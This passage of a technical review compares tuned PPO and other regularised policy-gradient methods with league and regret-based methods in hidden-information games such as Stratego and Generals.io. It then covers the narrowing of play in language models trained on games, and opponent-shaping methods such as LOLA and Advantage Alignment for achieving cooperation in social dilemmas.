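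Rudolph and colleagues point out that common policy gradient methods contain the main parts of MMD. PPO, for example, maximises return, can include an entropy bonus, and limits the size of each update by clipping. They therefore suspected that well-tuned PPO would match algorithms designed for games with hidden information.

One family of those algorithms comes from counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard way to solve such games when a table can hold the whole policy. At every information state, CFR tracks each action's regret, which is how much more the action would have earned than the current policy did, and favours the actions with the most regret. The average policy over all iterations converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. CFR is hard to combine with neural networks because regret estimates learned from sampled games are very noisy. ESCHER, a neural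 version of CFR, avoids much of that noise, but it explores by acting uniformly at random, which makes it hard to reach all the situations that matter.

The researchers compared seven algorithms on the five games with millions of information states for which they could calculate exact exploitability:

- **Policy gradients:** MMD, PPO and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a relative of PPO
- **Moving reference:** R-NaD
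- **Fictitious play:** NFSP
- **Double oracle:** PSRO
- **Regret minimisation:** ESCHER

For each algorithm in each game, the study tested 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds, a total of 5,250 runs. It then reran the five best combinations in each case with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs. The second stage matters because the best of 50 noisy results tends to look better than it is. Every run lasted 10 million steps and used a network of the same size.

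None of NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD outperformed the three policy gradient methods, which performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD came close to them or matched them in a few cases. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO did badly in most games, although in Dark Hex it sometimes found an exact equilibrium with one seed but not with another.

The paper plots most final exploitabilities but gives numbers for some. The MMD figures below are approximate and come from a check on the implementation. The PSRO columns show the spread over 50 combinations of settings. The last two columns cover exact methods that work through the whole game 512 times, which is impossible in a game like Stratego.

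| Game | MMD | PSRO, best 10% of settings | PSRO, median | Exact fictitious play | Exact CFR (discounted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.14 | 0.79 or below | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Plot only | 0.80 or below | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.0004 |
| 3 × 3 Dark Hex | Plot only | 0.72 or below | 1.00 | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |
| 3 × 3 Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.20 | 0.75 or below | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.001 |

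The median PSRO run was about as exploitable as a policy can be. Training each best response for 20 times as long made PSRO worse, probably because it completed fewer rounds within the 10 million steps. Fictitious play was slow even with exact best responses, so poor neural network training can't fully explain why NFSP lagged behind.

MMD also beat the older methods in direct matches. These are its average returns per game, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as -1. Each side moved first in half of the games.

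| Game | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 3 × 3 Dark Hex | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 3 × 3 Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Earlier papers probably found PPO so weak because they set the entropy bonus too low. The bonus had a very large effect on exploitability, and the best weights were between 0.05 and 0.2, but the default in seven popular software libraries is between 0 and 0.01. PPO run in self-play with these defaults therefore gets little or none of the regularisation it needs.

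The comparison favours policy gradients in some ways. The search for their entropy weight started from 0.05, which had already worked for MMD in similar games, while many of the settings for NFSP and PSRO started from examples written for Leduc poker or other general defaults. The limit of 10 million steps also disadvantages PSRO, which has to train a new policy in every round, and preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving with more steps. The researchers acknowledge these problems and note that they tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, which have dozens of successors. They did not test a league like AlphaStar's.

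The results are strong evidence for trying tuned PPO first, but weaker evidence that PPO finds safe policies. An exploitability of 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, a game on nine squares, still gives a worst-case opponent a clear advantage. Rudolph and colleagues kept the penalty weights constant during each run, so some of this exploitability may be bias that a declining penalty would have removed.

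### Ataraxos

Several of the same researchers applied this approach to Stratego. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, an agent that learned entirely through self-play. One network learns to arrange the pieces and another to move them. The regularisation and the size of the updates start large and shrink together. The researchers consider this coordination the main innovation in the training.

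Ataraxos also searches before each move. A third network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program samples several possible arrangements, plays out candidate moves in each, and estimates their value. It then applies one more regularised update, for the current decision only, and picks its move from the result.

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, in a 20-game series with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. The games were spread over three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the agent would not adapt, so he could look for weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly. He earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, on top of a fixed fee. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

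According to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026), the training cost under $8,000 for a week on 16 graphics processors plus four days on another four. DeepNash trained for two to three months on 1,024 nodes of specialised processors, which would cost an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million at current prices.

The match shows that an agent can become superhuman in a game with an enormous amount of hidden information without any opponent pool. The learning rule's share of the improvement is unclear from the match, because Ataraxos also had search, a very fast simulator and a different network.

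### The Generals.io agent

An agent for Generals.io is a cleaner test because it doesn't search. In this online strategy game, two players expand across a grid, build armies and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only the area around their own territory. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained the agent with PPO and an entropy bonus, only against a current copy of itself. The only rewards were +1 for a win and -1 for a loss.

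Training took seven days on four graphics processors. In the two-month trial that followed on the public ladder, the agent came first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. Including games up to September 2026, its record was 189-67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, and 32-18 against shimatetsu, the other top-rated human.

An earlier version of the project suffered a typical strategy collapse. In *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (2026), Straka reports that the agent, which began by imitating human games, always converged on all-out attack. This worked against many people but failed against those who knew how to defend and build a lasting advantage. Straka fixed the problem by adding rewards for land, armies and castles, and a pool of three past checkpoints. The agent then reached the top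 25, and Straka attributes most of the gain to the rewards.

The new agent dropped both repairs. It also used a simulator thousands of times faster, a different network and about 260 billion steps of experience, compared with 143 million samples for the old agent. The new agent did not need an opponent pool, but the ablations don't include one at the same scale, so a pool might still have made it stronger.

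The entropy weight fell from 0.05 to about 0.006 during training, and the learning rate fell from 0.0001 to about 0.00002. Straka and colleagues tried three pairs of schedules, and all three gave similar playing strength, so they suspected that the range matters more than the exact shape of the decline. They ran each pair only once and measured Elo, which can miss differences in exploitability.

Straka and colleagues also improved play with little extra computation by deploying a moving average of the network's weights over roughly the last 1,000 training iterations, instead of the latest network. From iteration 4,000 onwards, the average was stronger than the latest network at every checkpoint they tested, by 65 Elo points on average and 32 at the end. They suggest, but did not test, that the average retains responses to strategies that the latest network no longer uses. If so, averaging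 provides some of the benefit of fictitious play without storing any opponents.

### What remains of the case for leagues

These results weaken the case for starting with a league in a two-player zero-sum game. Tuned policy gradients did at least as well as the original pool methods in the one large comparison that measured exploitability, and two agents without pools have beaten the best human players of complicated games. A single learner is also much simpler to build and debug.

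A league may still help when the missing strategy is hard to discover. An entropy bonus makes individual actions more varied but is unlikely to produce a long, precise plan such as an effective air attack in StarCraft. Nobody has shown that a regularised learner without a pool would match AlphaStar's league with the same amount of computation.

The larger gap is in the testing. Sokota and colleagues judge Ataraxos in Stratego by its matches against people. Straka and colleagues use ladder games, matches against people and older bots, and tournaments between checkpoints, but report no test against an opponent trained to exploit their agent. An agent can beat people and still be exploitable, as KataGo's defeat by a trained opponent shows.

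Human opponents had some chance to find a weakness. Niemeijer spent three weeks looking for one, and Mithraaaa played the same frozen Generals.io agent 256 times. After the two-month trial, the agent won seven of eight more games against shimatetsu. This makes an obvious, easily learned weakness less likely, but a training run can search millions of games, including strategies no sensible person would try. Straka notes that the agent has since fallen to second on the ladder, so a stronger player exists, but this doesn't show that the agent has a specific flaw.

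The Generals.io agent would be easier to test. Its simulator runs more than 40 million frames a second on one processor, and the agent chooses each move with a single pass through a small network. Ataraxos searches before every move, so each practice game would take much more computation. Training the exploiter against Ataraxos without search would take less, but any weakness it found would have to be checked against the full program.

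A sensible starting point for a new agent in a game like these is PPO with an entropy weight between 0.05 and 0.2, followed by runs in which the weight and the learning rate decline together. The right weight may differ between programs because many versions of PPO rescale their estimates of how good each action is. The best way to choose it is therefore to measure exploitability, or an exploiter's winnings in a larger game, rather than the win rate in self-play. If a fresh exploiter keeps finding strategies that the agent never meets in training, a pool of opponents is worth the extra compute.

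## Narrowing in language models trained to play games

Most of the agents so far began with random play and learned by choosing moves directly. A language model begins with habits it picked up from text, and it plays by writing. The researcher puts the rules and the current position in a prompt, the model writes a reply, and a program reads the move from the reply. If the model reasons in writing first, its probability of making move $a$ in position $s$ is

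$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_c p(c \mid s)\, p(a \mid s, c)$$

where the sum runs over every piece of reasoning $c$ that it might write. A model could write a thousand different arguments for taking the centre square and still have zero entropy over moves. Training software usually logs a language model's entropy over words, so researchers have to measure the variety of its play separately, by sampling many replies to the same position.

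Play can narrow at any stage of making a language model into a player.

| Stage | What the researcher does | How play can narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Describes the game, perhaps with advice | The advice sends every game down the same path |
| Imitation | Trains the model on example moves | The model learns to ignore good moves that the examples omit |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards good moves or won games | Moves that become unlikely get little further practice |
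| Self-play | Makes the model play copies of itself | Games start to end the same way, which leaves nothing to learn from |

Changing the prompt can also narrow a model's play, even though it leaves the network unchanged. Sha and colleagues ran an automatic prompt optimiser on Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, to improve its tic-tac-toe. Over 200 games against a simple rule-based player, the model's games followed 96 different sequences of moves with the original prompt, but only six with the best prompt the optimiser found. The model's rating rose, but it still played much worse than a program that looks one move ahead.

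Reinforcement learning can make a small model competent, but its game results may not show whether its play is varied. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), an untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters forfeited 121 of 160 board games through illegal or unreadable moves. After training on single moves, it forfeited none of 154 and drew all 16 of its games against one commercial model, though it could have played the same game each time.

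### Reasoning before moving

In their main experiment, Sha and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on ordinary tic-tac-toe and three variants. One variant uses 15 cells, another the corners of two joined cubes, and the third a 5 × 5 grid on which four marks must form a square. For each game, the researchers chose 200 positions, half from the training data and half new, and sampled eight moves in each. They left out positions where every legal move is correct. Accuracy was the share of moves that a solver rated as optimal. The ratings for the 5 × 5 grid are approximate because the solver looks only four moves ahead there.

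The researchers compared the original model with two fine-tuned versions, and had all three answer both directly and after reasoning. Across four games and two sets of positions, this gave 24 comparisons. Reasoning lowered entropy in 21 of them, and in the other three the answers were almost deterministic with or without it. The original model lost the most variety. Accuracy rose substantially only in ordinary tic-tac-toe and barely changed or fell in the other games, so better play can't explain most of the narrowing. The researchers suggest that the model starts with a slight preference for one move and that its reasoning keeps reinforcing it, but they did not test this.

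Entropy estimates from eight samples are rough and tend to be too low. For a policy that chooses evenly among six moves, the estimate averages 2.04 bits, while the true entropy is 2.58. For an even choice between two moves, it averages 0.90 bits instead of 1. Because the error is larger for varied play, this bias probably makes the effect of reasoning look smaller than it is.

### One correct move or all of them

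The two fine-tuned versions learned by imitation from the same positions and the same number of examples. If a position had $K$ correct moves, one dataset repeated the solver's first choice $K$ times, while the other included each correct move once. Imitation training minimises the average of $-\log \pi(a)$ over the example moves. With a single repeated move, the minimum is at $\pi(a) = 1$, so a model that learns this dataset perfectly always plays that move in that position, and its entropy is zero. With all $K$ moves, the minimum gives each a probability of $1/K$, which has an entropy of $\log_2 K$.

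A more accurate model has to lose some variety, because it stops playing bad moves. To separate this loss from needless narrowing, Sha and colleagues calculated the highest entropy possible at each level of accuracy. If a position has $n$ legal moves, $k$ of them correct, and the model plays a correct one with probability $p$, the ceiling is

$$H_{\max} = h(p) + p\log_2 k + (1-p)\log_2(n-k)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. A policy reaches the ceiling by spreading its probability evenly among the correct moves and evenly among the wrong ones. For example, suppose two of six legal moves are correct.

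| Policy | Accuracy | Entropy (bits) | Ceiling (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six moves equally | 33% | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| Correct moves 40% each, wrong moves 5% each | 80% | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Both correct moves equally | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Always the same correct move | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Always the same wrong move | 0% | 0 | 2 |

Across training checkpoints, entropy fell mostly in the first few passes through the data, faster than accuracy rose. Models trained on one move per position ended with entropy far below the maximum, while models trained on all correct moves stayed closer to it. Estimating entropy from eight samples makes both groups appear further below the maximum than they are, but it can't explain the difference between them.

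Training on all correct moves was only a partial remedy, since models that answered without reasoning often remained less accurate. Combining all correct moves with reasoning worked best, roughly matching the accuracy of single-move training with reasoning while keeping much more variety. In both reasoning datasets, the example text assessed every legal move and ended by listing the correct ones. The single-move version then always took the solver's first choice, so that model learned part of its near-zero entropy directly from the data. The original model's loss of variety is therefore better evidence of the effect of reasoning itself.

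The paper shows accuracy and entropy for each game only in plots, but it gives numbers for an attempt to restore variety by raising the temperature $T$. Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results, so a higher $T$ makes unlikely replies more common.

| Change in temperature | Entropy gained, original model | Entropy gained after single-move training |
|---|---|---|
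| 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

Raising the sampling temperature does little to restore variety in a collapsed model. If the model gives one of two choices a 99% probability at a temperature of 1, that choice still has a 97% probability at 1.3. Preserving variety during training is therefore better than trying to add it afterwards. One way to preserve it is to train on all correct moves, but this requires a solver that can list them, which is rarely available in a large game.

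The study measured how narrow each model's play was, but not how easily an opponent could exploit it. A narrow policy can still be perfect in tic-tac-toe. A narrow model that plays badly is easier to exploit, because an opponent who finds one way to win can repeat it in every game. Several of the models were both narrow and far from perfect, so they are probably easy to exploit. But the researchers tested them only against four fixed opponents, ranging from a random player to the solver, and none of these adapted to the model it was playing. Ordinary tic-tac-toe is small enough to calculate an exact best response to each model, which would show how exploitable each one is in that game.

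### Self-play between language models

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, mainly to improve their general reasoning. One network played both sides. With plain policy gradients, training broke down in what the researchers call "thinking collapse". The model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within 100 or 200 updates (the paper gives both figures), and its average score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%.

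Their remedy was to keep a separate running average $b$ of the returns for each game and seat, and to learn from the difference:

$$b \leftarrow \alpha b + (1-\alpha)R, \qquad A = R - b$$

Here $R$ is the return from one game, $A$ replaces it in the policy gradient, and $\alpha$ sets how slowly the average changes. If the first player usually wins, a win from the second seat now counts for more. Subtracting such an average reduces noise in the gradient without changing the direction of the expected gradient. With the correction, the model kept writing 1,300 to 1,500 characters of reasoning, and its benchmark average rose from 40% to 47%.

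This solved a training problem, but it doesn't show that the resulting play was sound. The model won 51% to 52% of games against its own copy from 16 updates earlier, which could mean steady improvement, no improvement or cycling. It won 54% of tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model. Gemini was a weak opponent, since a perfect tic-tac-toe player never loses and even a random player beat Gemini 24.5% of the time. The trained model averaged 59.5% against Gemini across six games, but a standard instruction-tuned model without the game training averaged 57.6%.

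*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used stronger opponents. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, and tested it by playing each competitive game 1,000 times against either a search program or an equilibrium policy. In training, they compared each result only with others from the same seat, which made training more stable. The model that learned all three games improved by 28.7% in Leduc poker, which it had not trained on. Neither kind of opponent targets the model's particular mistakes, and the Hanabi scores come from self-play, not cross-play.

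Strategy collapse appeared more clearly in games that depend on conversation. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B by self-play on a negotiation game. The model's reward rose and its games grew longer, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell. Almost all the training games began to end the same way. Once that happens, $R$ equals $b$ in the formula above, so $A$ is zero and the model stops learning.

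Dual-scale evolutionary policy training (DEPT) checks for narrowing by tracking the entropy of the results (win, draw or loss) and two running averages of the return, one fast and one slow. If the averages agree and the results have little variety, it subtracts the highest value the fast average has reached from the return for the most common result, and the lowest value from the return for any other result. Suppose those values are 0.4 and -0.2, and nearly every game is a draw. With this adjustment at full strength, a draw counts as 0 - 0.4 = -0.4 and a win as 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, which encourages the model to try other strategies.

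The table shows average win rates against three commercial models. The harder versions of the games did not appear in training.

| Game | Best other method | DEPT | Harder version: best other method | Harder version: DEPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't Say It (trick the opponent into saying a secret word) | 45.9% | 56.7% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Negotiation | 20.7% | 32.4% | 14.5% | 15.4% |
| Two Dollar (split a sum of money) | 27.9% | 34.1% | 28.0% | 30.5% |

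DEPT clearly helped in the games used for training, but its lead shrank to between 1 and 2.5 percentage points in the harder versions. It also cannot distinguish a stuck model from a perfect one, so it would penalise two perfect tic-tac-toe players for always drawing. Unlike SPIRAL's correction, DEPT effectively changes the reward, so it suits games where an unvarying result is known to indicate a problem.

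Self-play also collapsed in hidden-role games such as Werewolves, where a majority team tries to identify a hidden minority by talking and voting. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared self-play, in which Qwen3-4B controlled both teams, with single-seat training, in which it controlled one player, frozen copies played its teammates, and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, played the other team. After 40 updates, models trained with either method won about 68% of the training games against Gemma. Near update 90, the self-play model began writing until it hit the length limit, and restarting the run did not help. All 12 single-seat runs finished without collapsing.

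A fixed opponent kept training stable, but the model learned some tricks that worked only on that opponent. The table shows the single-seat model's win rates across six games, including three it had trained on.

| Team and opponent | Before reinforcement learning | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma | 44.4% | 61.1% | 66.4% |
| Majority, against an unfamiliar model | 40.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% |
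| Hidden, against Gemma | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
| Hidden, against an unfamiliar model | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |

The model's skill at finding hidden players carried over to the new opponent, but its skill at deceiving did not. More training also made the model narrower, as its win rate against Gemma between updates 180 and 240 rose from 81.1% to 85.6% in the training games but fell from 54.4% to 44.7% in the other three. He et al. suggest a varied opponent pool to remedy the failure in deception, but they have not tested this.

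Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, widened the set of games instead of the set of opponents. A language model wrote 26 new two-player games, and the researchers expanded these and SPIRAL's three into 336 checked variants. SPIRAL's correction became unstable on this larger set. Scores peaked early, usually within 40 updates, and then fell well below where they started. With so many variants, each running average had too few games behind it. The researchers replaced it with

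$$b = \frac{K\bar y + \kappa m}{K + \kappa}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average return from $K$ other recent games of the same kind and seat, $m$ is a prediction based on the game's rules and size, and $\kappa$ sets how much weight the prediction gets. This raised Qwen3-4B's average on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 62.5% to 64.9%, compared with 62.7% for SPIRAL's correction. Those benchmarks test reasoning outside games, so they are little evidence that a wider set of games makes play harder to exploit.

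### Old tasks in new words

A model that writes its own practice tasks can also narrow by returning to the same kinds of task in different words. In R-Zero, a 2025 method, one copy of a language model (the Challenger) writes maths questions and another (the Solver) answers each one several times. If a share $s$ of the answers agree with the most common one, the Challenger receives a reward of $\min(s, 1-s)$, which is highest when half of them agree. It loses reward for questions that share wording with others in the same batch. The Solver then learns from its own most common answers.

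*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's questions became more repetitive even as this penalty fell. The paper identifies two forms of false diversity. In the first, each batch looks varied, but the Challenger returns to questions from earlier rounds, much as a cycling agent returns to old strategies. In the second, the questions have different stories but need the same method. For example, one might give the total number of heads and legs in a group of chickens and rabbits and ask how many there are of each animal, while another asks the same about cars and motorcycles, given the total number of vehicles and wheels.

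R-Diverse has a remedy for each:

- **Memory.** The method stores questions from every round and penalises the Challenger for a new question that is too close to any one of them, or to all of them on average. Old questions also make up 30% of the Solver's training data, so that it doesn't forget how to answer them.
- **Comparing methods of solution.** A second language model turns each question into a short program with the names and story removed. The penalties then compare the programs instead of the wording.

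The table gives average scores on seven maths benchmarks.

| Model and method | Before training | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, R-Zero | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, R-Diverse | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Zero | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Diverse | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

After three rounds, R-Diverse was only slightly ahead of R-Zero. Its main benefit was that its scores kept rising, while R-Zero lost nearly all of its gain on the smaller model. On that model, R-Diverse scored 49.6 without the memory penalty and 50.5 without the comparison of programs, so each remedy seems to prevent much of the decline by itself.

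The direct evidence of greater variety is less certain. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated 84% of R-Zero's questions as repeats by the last round, up from 71%, while R-Diverse's share fell from 59% to 53%. The judge was told to count any two questions that use the same technique as repeats and to lean towards "duplicate" when unsure, which probably inflates all four figures. It also compared each question only with its three nearest neighbours, chosen by the similarity measure that R-Diverse trains against, which may favour R-Diverse.

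Other work suggests that variety is not enough to prevent collapse if the model trains on bad questions. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studied a similar pair of models on programming tasks and found that removing the filter on training data caused irreversible collapse under every reward design tested. R-Diverse also filters its questions by how far the Solver's answers agree, so its results do not show that penalising repetition would work without a filter.

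## When both players learn to defect

A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by defecting but all lose if everyone defects. Every agent in such a game can learn correctly and still do badly. Most of the failures described so far involved a problem with learning, but this one comes from the incentives, so a better optimiser only reaches the bad outcome sooner.

### One round

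In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the agent cooperates with probability $p$ and the other player with probability $q$, the agent's average payoff is

$$J_1 = 3pq + 5(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p + 4q - pq$$

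and its gradient with respect to the agent's own probability of cooperating is

$$\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial p} = -(1+q)$$

This is negative for every $q$. Defecting gains 1 against a defector and 2 against a cooperator, so an agent that follows its own gradient always moves towards defection. A softmax policy multiplies the gradient by $p(1-p)$, which changes the speed but not the direction.

Suppose both players start by cooperating 50% of the time and earn 2.25 each. If one of them drops to 40% alone, its payoff rises to 2.40. But the other player has the same gradient and drops too, so both end up with 2.04. Each further step has the same effect until both always defect and earn 1. Each player has then lost the other's cooperation. By the formula, that cooperation adds $4 - p$, which is at least 3, to the agent's payoff, but in a single round nothing the agent does can bring it about.

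### Repeated rounds

When the same players meet again, each can respond to what the other did before. The best-known way to do so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ per round, three patterns of play against tit-for-tat earn

- always cooperating: $\dfrac{3}{1-\gamma}$
- always defecting: $5 + \dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$
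- alternating, starting with defection: $5 + 0 + 5\gamma^2 + \dots = \dfrac{5}{1-\gamma^2}$

Multiplying the first two returns by $1-\gamma$ shows that steady cooperation beats constant defection when $3 > 5 - 4\gamma$, which means $\gamma > 1/2$. It beats alternation when $3(1+\gamma) > 5$, which means $\gamma > 2/3$. The table gives the same returns as averages per round.

| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
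|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 4.20 | 4.17 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3.40 | 3.57 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2.60 | 3.13 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1.40 | 2.63 |

No other pattern beats the best of these three. The agent's situation varies only in whether tit-for-tat is about to cooperate or defect, so a best response needs only one fixed move for each case. Above 2/3, steady cooperation is therefore a best response to tit-for-tat, and two tit-for-tat players form a Nash equilibrium in which both earn 3 a round.

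Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever the discount factor, because cooperating with an opponent who defects regardless only lowers a player's payoff by 1 each round. Learning can therefore settle on the worse equilibrium, as in the stag hunt. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) call this the problem of equilibrium selection.

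### Why independent learners miss cooperation

Independent learners each follow the gradient of their own return and treat the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Their starting point is what usually decides the outcome. Let $r$ be how much more likely the other player is to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects. Cooperating now costs $1+q$, and it raises the other player's chance of cooperating in the next round by $r$, so it pays only if

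$$\gamma\, r\,(4-p) > 1 + q$$

For tit-for-tat, $r = 1$. For a newly initialised network, $r$ is close to zero, because its moves hardly depend on what happened before. If both players cooperate 50% of the time and $\gamma = 0.96$, both learn to defect unless each is about 45 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the other's cooperation than after its defection. Once they defect, situations that follow cooperation become rare, so neither gets much practice at rewarding it.

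*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) demonstrated this with exact gradients and the same discount factor. In its version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player -1 a round and mutual defection gives each -2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged -1.98.

### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

The remedy in that paper, known as LOLA, was the first method of opponent shaping, meaning learning that takes into account how one's own actions change what the other player learns. A LOLA agent assumes that the other player is about to take one ordinary gradient step of size $\eta$, and maximises its own return after that step. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two players' policy weights, the update is proportional to

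$$\nabla_{\theta_1} J_1 + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2} J_1)^\top\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} J_2$$

The first term is the usual gradient. The second term multiplies the agent's gain from a change in the other player's weights by the agent's influence over that change.

Shaping works only when the game is repeated. In the one-shot game, the other player's gradient is $-(1+p)$, so cooperating more increases that player's incentive to defect. LOLA's second term is $-\eta(4-p)$, so it moves towards defection faster than an independent learner. In the repeated game, the agent can also change how strongly it responds to cooperation. A stronger response makes cooperation more rewarding for the other player, so that player's next update moves towards cooperation.

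Pairs of LOLA agents averaged -1.06 a round and mostly learned tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played an independent learner, the LOLA agent scored -1.28 and the learner scored -1.54. Both did better than two independent learners playing each other.

LOLA is hard to use in larger systems because it needs the other player's weights, payoffs and learning rule. In a grid game where players collect coins, LOLA agents picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's weights, but only about 60% when they had to estimate them. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA is also inconsistent when both players use it, because each assumes the other is an ordinary learner. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) reports that LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of weights, which makes it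 impractical for language models.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper way to get a similar effect. They assume that the other player favours actions that bring it high returns. The agent's later behaviour affects those returns, so the agent can encourage an action that helped it by treating the other player well afterwards, and discourage a harmful one by doing the opposite. In the policy gradient, this amounts to replacing the agent's advantage $A^1_t$ in round $t$ with

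$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t$$

Here $A^2_t$ is the other player's advantage, $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect, and the bracket adds up the agent's own past advantages, weighting recent rounds more heavily. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the version for larger groups, with one such term for each other player.

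The table shows what the update does in the second round of a prisoner's dilemma between two untrained agents that cooperate half the time whatever happens. An average round is worth 2.25, so each advantage is the payoff minus 2.25. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the update weights the other player's advantage by 1.62 times the agent's first-round advantage. The table covers all four combinations of the signs of these two advantages when the other player cooperates in the second round.

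| First round | Weight | Agent's move now | Own advantage | Other's advantage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1.22 | Cooperate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.66 |
| Both cooperated | 1.22 | Defect | 2.75 | -2.25 | 0.02 |
| Only the agent cooperated | -3.65 | Cooperate | 0.75 | 0.75 | -1.98 |
| Only the agent cooperated | -3.65 | Defect | 2.75 | -2.25 | 10.95 |

An ordinary policy gradient would favour defection in both cases, by 2.75 to 0.75. With the extra term, the update pushes the agent towards tit-for-tat, so it learns to cooperate after the other player cooperates and to defect after the other player defects. This holds whatever the agent's own first move was, because its advantage is positive whenever the other player cooperates and negative whenever the other player defects.

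Duque and colleagues' agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, averaged over ten training runs, but that result may be fragile. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tried to reproduce it before a tournament and failed in all six runs. Duque and colleagues had not released code for the experiment, and their paper doesn't list its payoffs, so Lee and colleagues had to rebuild the method. A missing detail could explain the failure.

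### Language models in three dilemmas

Language models might avoid mutual defection because their pretraining text includes a great deal about cooperation. Piche and colleagues tested this by training open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on three games of ten rounds each.

- **Iterated prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are the ones used above. The prompt calls the moves A and B and never names the game, so that the models can't just recall what they have read about it.
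- **Split No-Comm.** Two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players can see all the values. They state at the same time how many they want. If they ask for too many, each gets a share in proportion to its request.
- **Trust-and-Split.** The players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the winning hand makes a coin worth 10 to its holder instead of 1. They exchange one message each before making their requests.

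Every model family became greedy in every game when the agents learned independently. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above the payoff for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins. When both do this, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If they gave all ten to whoever valued them more, they would average 50.

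The researchers then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, using eight random seeds. They estimated advantages by comparing each game's return with the average return of other games that had the same random deal. The table gives average payoffs per round in the two splitting games, with the first-named agent's payoff listed first. The 127.5 is calculated from the rules, and the other figures are measured.

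| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperative with cooperative | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
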